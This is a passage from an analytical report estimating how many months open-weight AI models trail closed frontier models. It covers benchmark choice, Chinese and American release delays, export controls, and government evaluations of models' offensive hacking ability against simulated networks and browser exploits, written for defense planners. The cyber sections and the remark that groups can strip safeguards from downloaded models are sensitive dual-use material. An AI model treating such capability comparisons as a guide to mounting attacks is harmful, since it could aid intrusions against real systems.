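He didn't trust the forecast, so he repeated the calculation on all 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis made available to him. For each month, he averaged the lag across all the benchmarks. The line through those averages was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. Much of the fall on the headline index therefore seems to come from programming, where open-weight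 developers had made their largest gains.

The gap had not closed on that date, when Raschka measured the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as 93 days behind closed models on the Progress Index.

Raschka used a different index from the one in the forecast, which could change the estimate by some weeks but is unlikely to account for the whole three months. On the forecast's own index, the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was still three points behind the closed leader on September 1, according to Mozilla, even after the release of K3. In mid-June, a few days before Dborin's post, yaroslavvb had estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on that index. The December estimate of about three months is close to the June figure, whereas the forecast line fell to zero between those dates.

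Dborin's flat average did better, but December's result doesn't confirm it either. December's three-month lag is well below his average of five, and the lag on one composite index can differ from the average lag across 18 separate tests. In June the two measures already differed by more than a month. A proper test would repeat his calculation with the December models.

A straight line fits this kind of data poorly because the lag grows between open-weight releases and then drops suddenly. K3 matched a level that closed models had reached on April 23, 2026, so on November 3 its users were 194 days behind. The next day Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, and anyone who switched to it was 64 days behind. Forecasting the lag on a particular date therefore mostly means guessing which models will come out shortly before then.

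Moving a trend line's start date by six months can change its forecast by almost two decades. In Raschka's series, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in July 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The lag reaches zero in the summer of 2028 on a line from R1 to K3.1 Pro, and in 2047 on a line from Llama 3.1 to K3.1 Pro. Neither is a serious prediction, but both use the same method as the chart that pointed to December 3.

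Mozilla's figures imply another forecast of this kind. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so this gap, 0.8 of a doubling, corresponds to the lag of 4.4 months. For open-weight models, task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around the summer of 2027. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's analysis, and a small error in either doubling time would change that date a lot. If the doubling time for open-weight models were 4.7 months, for example, they would need more than two years to catch up.

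## Why public and private tests give different lags

The longest recent estimates of the lag come from private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, usually with the answers. In the WeirdML team's study of 17 benchmarks, the lag was four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The difference matters for judging military leads because public benchmarks include few of the tasks that armed forces care about.

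The public tests in that study include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and several older tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The private tests include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and METR's measurements of task length. The study contains about 110 lags, roughly six or seven per benchmark, covering more than two years.

With so few data points, the choice of tests matters a lot, and the private tests differ from the public ones in more than secrecy. All three reasoning tests were private, and reasoning had the longest lags of any category. The eight private tests also include two closely related pairs (ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, and FrontierMath and its hardest tier), so they provide less independent evidence than eight unrelated tests would.

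Several of the private tests are not fully private either. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the questions through its developer's interface. Both could raise closed models' scores and lengthen the measured lag. To keep their questions secret, some testers ran the Chinese models on third-party servers, where software faults can make a model perform worse. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which data points to accept, and the team overruled it only to accept more.

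Most of these problems would make the private lag look too long, so eight to ten months is more likely an overestimate than an underestimate for these tests. But the team suspects that the lag on real work is even longer, because closed developers have more varied data and more business customers. Private tests don't always show a long lag, since Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months comes from METR's tasks, which are private.

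### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much one model's lag can depend on the tests:

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
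| FrontierScience | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (math) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (math) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (math) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by at most three points on the three math tests. On OTIS-AIME, which has only 30 problems, three points is about one problem. Both models solve nearly every problem, so the tests could not show even a large difference in mathematical ability.

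PortBench leaves much more room for scores to differ. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and is scored on how many hidden test cases the new version passes. CAISI wrote the tasks and has not published them. GPT-5.5 scores 78% and V4 Pro 44%. V4 Pro trails by about as much on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions only a few outside companies may have seen.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. That implies a lag of two months instead of CAISI's eight. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure for GPQA-Diamond, and most of CAISI's own public tests give a similar picture, so DeepSeek did not need to inflate any scores to get its result. On the six public tests that don't involve hacking, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four and trails it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench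 Verified. An analyst with only those six results would probably also have put V4 Pro about two months behind.

CAISI's longer lag therefore comes mainly from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. But CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test, is public, and V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by more on it than on any other test in the table. Because CAISI weights its five domains equally, the two private tests make up about 30% of the overall result and the hacking test another 20%. The two-month and eight-month estimates therefore differ partly because they cover different subjects.

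A large score gap on a private test can also correspond to a fairly short lag. Closed models first scored around 40% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025 and then improved very quickly. V4 Pro's 46% came about five months later, although it was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 by then. (The comparison is rough, since CAISI averages the scores differently from the test's owner.)

### The new Artificial Analysis index

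Artificial Analysis, on whose index V4 Pro had a lag of only 2.2 months, moved toward private tests in the fall of 2026. In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had saturated it, added a private test of office work, and gave private tests more weight "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On October 27, it introduced version 5 of the index, in which tests with private questions or answers have 60% of the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

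The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points on the previous version to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. But Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

Private questions are only part of the reason for the wider gap. Artificial Analysis gave enough detail to compare the best closed and open-weight scores on five of the nine tests:

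| Test | Weight | Private? | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | Yes | 46% | 28% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | Yes | 72% | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 10% | No | Below 67% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | No | 63% | 34% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | No | 68% | 37% |

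The gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which Artificial Analysis lists as not private. Opus 5.5 beats K3.1 Pro by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. After weighting, these leads come to 3.1 and 3.8 points, so the two public tests account for about 7 of the 12 points.

Terminal-Bench-Science is new to the index and still at version 0.1, so developers have had little time to prepare for it. The revision also removed tests on which open-weight models had done well, including GDPval-AA, a public test in which AI judges compare two models' work on professional tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a rating of 1668 on it and Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1760. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap that size means the judges would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 37% of the time.

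Artificial Analysis did not convert the 12 points into months, but it launched its Progress Index the same day. When the weights came out a week later, Raschka used the index to put K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. The score gap was thus much larger on the new tests, but the lag was not long.

### What causes the difference

The simplest explanation is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores, then repeated the estimate without the benchmarks that an audit had flagged as contaminated. The ranking hardly changed (agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the distances between models did. A lag depends mostly on the ranking, so contamination may distort score gaps more than lags. Still, a few models changing places near the top could shift a lag by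 months.

Artificial Analysis revised its own knowledge test by removing the questions it had made public, along with some that had become too easy, and adding new ones. Models then scored only two points lower on average. Neither this result nor Zhu's compares open-weight models with closed ones, so contamination could still raise one group's scores more than the other's.

Developers can also train toward a test without seeing its questions. SemiAnalysis notes that they can easily raise their models' scores on a public benchmark by building training tasks that closely resemble it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than closed American developers do, because the Chinese developers need to be seen keeping up to attract investors and users.

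Results on software tests fit this explanation. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the well-known SWE-Bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench. K3.1 Pro leads every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the best open-weight model on the private FrontierCode is 18 points behind. None of these tests is close to its ceiling.

But some closed models also score much lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified. GPT-5.4 mini scores 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% to 81%, but lost on PortBench, 61% to 78%. Either developers of closed models train toward SWE-Bench too, or PortBench is better at separating strong programmers from weaker ones. So a large drop from a public test to a private one is not enough to show that an open-weight developer has gamed the public one.

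Score ceilings explain the ties in mathematics. They also shorten the measured lag, because an open-weight model that solves 96% of a test matches every closed model that could not score higher. But ceilings cannot explain why K3.1 Pro scores so much higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on Terminal-Bench-Science, where even the best model fails more than a third of the tasks.

Narrower training of open-weight models after pretraining would explain that contrast. Closed developers can learn from the many people who use their coding agents at work, and Interconnects expects this to become a clear advantage. It also finds closed models more robust and more useful than open-weight models with similar scores. If open-weight developers train their models on a smaller range of tasks, those models should do well on familiar kinds of tasks and fall behind on unfamiliar ones, whether or not the questions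 are public. The results on Terminal-Bench-Science and CTF-Archive-Diamond both fit this explanation.

Distillation could have the same effect, because a model can copy a stronger model's answers without learning to solve new problems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. Benchmarks alone cannot distinguish distillation from narrow training, since both would lead to poor results on unfamiliar tasks. Telling them apart would require comparing models that differ only in how much they learned from a rival's outputs, and developers do not publish enough about their training data to allow this.

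A task's familiarity seems to matter more than the secrecy of its questions. Secrecy helps mainly by keeping a task unfamiliar, and a new public test can also be unfamiliar for a while.

### Objections to the longer estimates

Because PortBench is private, nobody outside CAISI can check whether its tasks are fair or its scoring works properly. Private questions can also reach only one side. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but sent its questions to the American models through cloud services. These are good reasons not to rely on PortBench alone. They matter less for the general finding that open-weight models trail by a considerable margin, because several organizations with different private tests have found the same thing.

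CAISI is also part of the US government, and the US is competing with China in AI. In September 2025, CAISI announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks" and warned that the models might endanger national security. CAISI could therefore be inclined to choose tests on which Chinese models do badly.

CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before evaluating V4 Pro and did not select any based on results. That would rule out dropping tests because V4 Pro did well on them, and the published results include three math tests on which V4 Pro nearly tied with GPT-5.5. The selection could still be biased, because CAISI could have known from earlier models where Chinese developers were weak. However, a biased agency would have had good reason to keep testing abstract reasoning, which CAISI dropped from its evaluation of GLM-5.2.

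Other groups' results also make it unlikely that bias explains most of the lag. The 17-benchmark study, which has no connection to CAISI, found an even longer lag on private tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reached a similar figure. Britain's AISI also found a large gap when it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, although a joint test by two allied governments is a weaker check than an independent one.

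Testers may also run open-weight models in ways that lower their scores. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommend and reproduced some of their published scores, so a serious fault in its setup is unlikely. But GLM-5.2's math scores were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt written by Z.ai. For programming and hacking, CAISI ran all the models with the same general-purpose agent software, which may suit some of them better than others.

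An error of that size would not remove the lag. If a better setup raised V4 Pro's PortBench score from 44% to 54%, its odds of success would rise by about half, or 70 points on CAISI's scale. At the American pace of 460 points in eight months, a 70-point gain takes a little over a month. Even if V4 Pro improved this much on every test, it would still be almost seven months behind.

The last objection is that open-weight models do more for the same money. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.04 for V4 Pro and $0.99 for GPT-5.5. A user could run V4 Pro about 25 times for the price of running GPT-5.5 once. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 93% of the time.

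This helps only if the user can tell which attempt worked and the model has some chance of success. The saving is also much smaller when compared with a closed model of similar ability. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Low cost is an advantage for routine, high-volume work, but it doesn't change when a model first becomes able to do something.

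### Which lag a defense planner should use

A planner should assume a lag of about eight months, plausibly six to ten, for a rival that downloads an open-weight model and uses it unmodified. Military tasks are more like the unfamiliar tests than the well-known ones, because commercial developers have had little reason to tune their open-weight models for military use. Eight months was CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. It is also at the lower end of the 17-benchmark study's range, and that range is probably somewhat too high.

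A rival can also train the model further on its own military tasks, and K3.1 Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggests that open-weight models can catch up quickly on the kinds of work their developers prepare for. A planner deciding how long to rely on an advantage should therefore assume the lower end of the public-test range, about four months. If the rival takes eight, the planner will have prepared too early, which usually does less harm than preparing four months too late.

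## Why the open-weight lag is not the same as a country's lag

A lag of four to eight months applies to a rival that downloads its models. China, the rival that American planners worry about most, has no need to, because its own companies train most of the best open-weight models. It may also have better ones that nobody outside has seen. The third premise, that any rival state is at most as far behind as open-weight models are, runs together several comparisons:

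| Comparison | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Open against closed | Best closed model on public offer | Best model anyone can download |
| China against the United States | Best American model | Best Chinese model, open or closed |
| Released against unreleased | Best model a developer has | Best model it has released |
| States with leading developers against states without any | Best model the United States or China has | Best model another state can run |

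Most published lags compare open models with closed ones. They say something about China only because the best open-weight models happen to be Chinese.

### How far China trails the United States

Epoch AI has measured China's lag on the ECI, including closed Chinese models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and every model that set the frontier was American. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models over nearly the same period was only three months.

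China's lag is longer than the open-weight lag partly because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shortened only the open-weight lag. The rest of the difference may come from the rule for deciding when one model has matched another, which can shift an average lag by two months. Including closed Chinese models cannot explain the difference, since it gives China more chances to catch up and can only shorten its lag.

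The closed Chinese models in these data were no better than the open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 points in September 2025, the same as an open-weight Qwen3 model from July. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 was 2.5 points ahead of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. So until the spring of 2026, Chinese companies seem to have released the weights of models about as good as the ones they kept closed.

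In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the ECI, or about six months behind based on the two countries' trend lines. The same method gave less than two months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. SPAR (2026), a tracker of 447 models, found in March that the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Still, most direct comparisons, including CAISI's, put China four to eight months behind. That is somewhat longer than the usual estimates of the open-weight lag, and these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test.

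### What open weights guarantee, and what they don't

Any government with enough suitable chips can run the best open-weight model, so it trails the public frontier by at most the open-weight lag plus the time it needs to set the model up. On December 3, 2026, the open-weight lag was 93 days.

The limit says nothing about models that a developer keeps to itself. If an American company has had a better model for four months without releasing it, a state that relies on downloads is four months further behind than the public comparison suggests. The follower may be holding models back as well, which shortens the real lead:

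lead in best-held models = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

A side's best-held model is the most capable one it has, released or not. A side's release delay is the time between when it first has a capability and when it releases a model with it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese developer finishes an equal model in September and releases it in October. The public lag is five months, from May to October. The American developer waited four months to release its model and the Chinese developer waited one, so the real lead was 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 months, from January to September. If the American developer had waited one month and the Chinese developer four, with the same public lag, the real lead would have been only two months.

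The relation also means that the public lag can shrink without the follower getting any faster. If American developers start holding their models for two months longer, and nothing else changes, the public lag falls by two months. scaling01 thinks something like this happened in July 2026, and that K3 seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models while release rules were uncertain. That was partly a guess about what the companies had finished training, but there is good evidence that they had begun to delay releases.

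### American models held back in 2026

The known dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview make it possible to test the relation on a real case. Anthropic's staff had an early version on February 24, 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's report on the model. The public learned of the model through a data leak in March, and Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. On June 9, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

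That makes a release delay of 105 days. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were about equally capable, at 161 and 160 ECI points. In Raschka's series, the first open-weight model to score higher than Fable 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 148 days after Fable 5. Artificial Analysis had published a score for K3.1 Pro eight days before that, so Moonshot's own delay was at least eight days. The lead in best-held models was then

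148 + 105 − 8 = 245 days,

or about eight months, compared with a public lag of just under five.

This estimate of the lead could easily be a month or two off in either direction, but the American delay was long enough to matter. The version that Anthropic's staff used in February may have been weaker than the one the company later described, and Moonshot probably had K3.1 Pro for longer than eight days before publishing it. Both would make the lead shorter. But Anthropic must have finished training its model some time before giving it to staff, which would make the lead longer.

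Moonshot still matched Mythos Preview sooner than expected. In July, scaling01 had projected that a Chinese model would do so 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced on April 7, depending on the trend line. Moonshot took about seven months on Raschka's index, which may favor Chinese models more than the ECI does.

For some capabilities, the delay continued after June. Fable 5's safeguards stop ordinary users from using it to hack infrastructure or asking it about sensitive areas of biology. Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners, a group that had grown to roughly 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted organizations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Lags calculated from public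 models exclude the Mythos models, which are the ones an armed force would probably want.

The government has caused delays as well. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Full access returned on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

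The episode also hurt American users. The American government and its armed forces cannot necessarily use a model just because an American company has it. The relation gives the lead between developers, so the lead between states may be smaller.

Two weeks after the controls began, the Trump administration pressured OpenAI into limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to users vetted by the government, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. By scaling01's dates, GPT-5.6 Sol launched on July 9, so this delay lasted only about 13 days. A June 2 executive order had directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, according to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according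 to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If reviews become routine, each one will hide part of the American lead while the review lasts.

Delaying a model's training, unlike delaying only its release, shrinks a company's real lead, because the company itself gets the model later. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

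### Chinese models held back in 2026

Chinese developers' delays are harder to measure. Analysts can see the time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights, which was 11 days for Moonshot's K3. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how long the company had the finished model before launch, and that was probably the longer part of the delay.

Some models now launch without open weights. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights, and said the model rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In early December, it published the weights of a small model from the same family, Qwen4-35B-A3B. If Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba says, China's best public model may now be ahead of its best open-weight one. China would then be closer to the American frontier than the open-weight lag suggests.

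A delay can be temporary. Z.ai was late in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but by October 16 Epoch AI ranked it the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. Developers can also publish weaker versions of the models they have. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make releasing the weights safer. Tests of those weights would understate what the companies could give to their own government.

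On December 3, a document on DeepSeek's website set out when the company would withhold weights. It sorts each new model into one of three tiers:

| Tier | How capable the model is | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best existing open-weight model | Routine safety tests |
| L2 | Level with or above the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and internal approval |
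| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

DeepSeek would rate a model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore set a record in mathematics and still be in the lowest tier for cyberattacks. DeepSeek would also test the model without the safeguards of its online service, because those do not come with the weights.

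In the four risk areas, the extra conditions would apply to every release that could shorten the open-weight lag. An L1 model cannot shorten it, because a better model is already available to download. A model that sets a new open-weight record falls in L2 or L3, and one that closes the gap entirely falls in L3, where the conditions are strictest. If other Chinese developers adopted similar rules, open-weight models might stay some months behind in hacking even after China had caught up.

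It is unclear whether DeepSeek will follow the policy. By December 4 the document had disappeared from the company's website, and Guancha had to rely on copies users had saved. DeepSeek also begins the document by affirming its commitment to open weights. The document is better evidence that DeepSeek has considered withholding a frontier model than that it has decided to do so.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights

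Chinese companies have strong reasons to keep publishing their models' weights. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* described a wave of new releases that month. But *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warns that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models, which has mattered a great deal, may not last. A company has less reason to give a model away once it is good enough to sell, and a government that sees military value in a model has a reason to block its release.

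If they all stopped publishing weights, nobody could take back the ones already published. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open-weight model, and the lag would keep growing, until someone else, most likely an American company, published a better one.

American open-weight models are further behind. On December 3, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, nearly twice K3.1 Pro's lag. If Ergo is typical, the open-weight lag would eventually settle at about six months instead of three, even though China's engineers would be no further behind. The lag would then measure how much American companies were willing to give away. Meta, for one, said in August that it planned to publish the weights of its flagship model, Muse Spark 1.2.

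For the US armed forces, or any ally that also refuses to use Chinese models, the best open-weight model they would accept is now about three months behind the best one available to their rivals. They can partly make up for this by using closed American models, if the developer and the US government allow it.

Analysts could still measure China's lag, though less precisely, from models that its companies offered only through an interface. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2 points, a width equal to almost a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The interval for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking is only about four points wide. One model of each kind is weak evidence, but open-weight models should be easier to measure because anyone can run them on a new benchmark, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may test it. Outsiders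 could not measure a model reserved for the Chinese government at all.

### States and groups without a leading developer

A middle power with no leading AI company can use closed models with another country's permission, download open ones, or train its own. The June export controls showed how quickly access to closed models can disappear, and they caused alarm in Europe about dependence on American AI, according to Eye on AI's *The Trump administration's ban on Anthropic's AI models is a licensing regime*. A few countries have tried training their own. Mozilla describes how a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, code and training data. Switzerland has full control of the model, but that doesn't make it competitive with K3.1 Pro.

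For most such states, downloading open-weight models is the easiest way to stay within months of the public frontier, and they can retrain their copy on secret data without showing it to anyone. But they still depend on whoever publishes the next model. A state that downloaded K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and got no newer model afterward would be more than a year behind by the end of 2027, unless it could improve K3.1 Pro on its own.

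Many of these states would also need more hardware, and almost all the chips that can run K3 come from American companies, as Froman and McGuire note. Mozilla's figures suggest that a state can lose more capability from a shortage of chips than from a lack of closed models. On September 1, a closed model led the Intelligence Index. The best open-weight model trailed it by three points, the best model that fits on a single server by ten, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip by 23.

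Non-state groups face the same constraint more severely. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. An armed group or criminal gang with one good desktop computer might therefore be about a year behind the public frontier, and one that could rent or steal time on a larger machine might be only months behind. Either group could also remove the model's safeguards, so it would face none of the restrictions that Anthropic put on Fable 5. The open-weight lag is thus a better guide for planners to their weakest opponents than to their strongest. The weakest depend on published models, while a state with its own leading developers may already have something better.

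## The lag in cyber operations and other military tasks

The argument's second premise is that the lag on general benchmarks also holds for capabilities that matter in war. Cyber operations are the best test of this because governments worry about AI-assisted hacking and measure it closely. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind at hacking, about the same as on general benchmarks. But these estimates come from simulated targets with no active defense, and there is far less evidence on other military uses.

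### Short tasks and long attacks

The most detailed estimate is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that test single skills, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, while the eight hardest usually require more than ten years' experience.

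GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even at release. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this test, so AISI's published range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

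For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests found a lag of six to ten months. The lag has since shortened to four to seven months, but the difference in ability may have grown. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the British government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight. At those rates, the leader would have been 1.7 to 2.4 times as capable as the follower under the earlier lag, and would be 2 to 3.4 times as capable now.

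The open-weight models were cheaper to run. One attempt at the network, using the full allowance of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, where prices may differ.

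AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. The networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

### Why Kimi K3 did worse on full attacks

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, a model tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and earns partial credit for partial progress.

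| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | None | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Its average score was still almost half that of the best American models. For a military planner, the failure to achieve full code execution matters more than the average score, because a partial exploit is seldom a usable weapon.

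K3's average results still imply a fairly short lag. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2. That would put K3 at most about five months behind, slightly less than the six months McGuire cited. But nobody could calculate a lag on full code execution in July, because K3 had not yet matched any closed model that could do it.

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. This is the right test for comparing states, since a government could arrange the same access for its armed forces, but it is unsuitable for judging what a criminal could get from a public chatbot.

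K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. According to UK AISI / CAISI, the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. Small differences in reliability at each step can produce a gap this wide. If a model completes each step with the same probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of completing all 32 steps is *p*³². A model that succeeds at 98.7% of steps would complete about 65% of attacks, while one that succeeds at 93% would complete about 10%, even though the two would look similar on a test of single steps.

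The formula does not account for the fact that a model can often retry a failed step in a real attack. With these probabilities, it predicts that the two models would reach steps 26 and 12 on average, somewhat short of the actual 28.5 and 17. Steps also differ in difficulty, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 looks more like one hard obstacle than a gradual accumulation of errors. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. If a model lacks a skill, an armed force could have a specialist take over for that step. But a model that loses track of its plan needs supervision throughout, which removes much of the benefit of automating the attack.

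Extra computing can make up for some of a model's weakness. The firm Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in human working time. By this measure, the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens. Task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than GLM-5's lag.

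A rival with an older model could therefore match the leader by spending more on each attack, but only if the leader did not do the same. When AISI raised its own limit to 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. Outside a simulation, repeated attempts also carry a risk, because each failure may alert the defenders.

### What a jump at the frontier does to the lag

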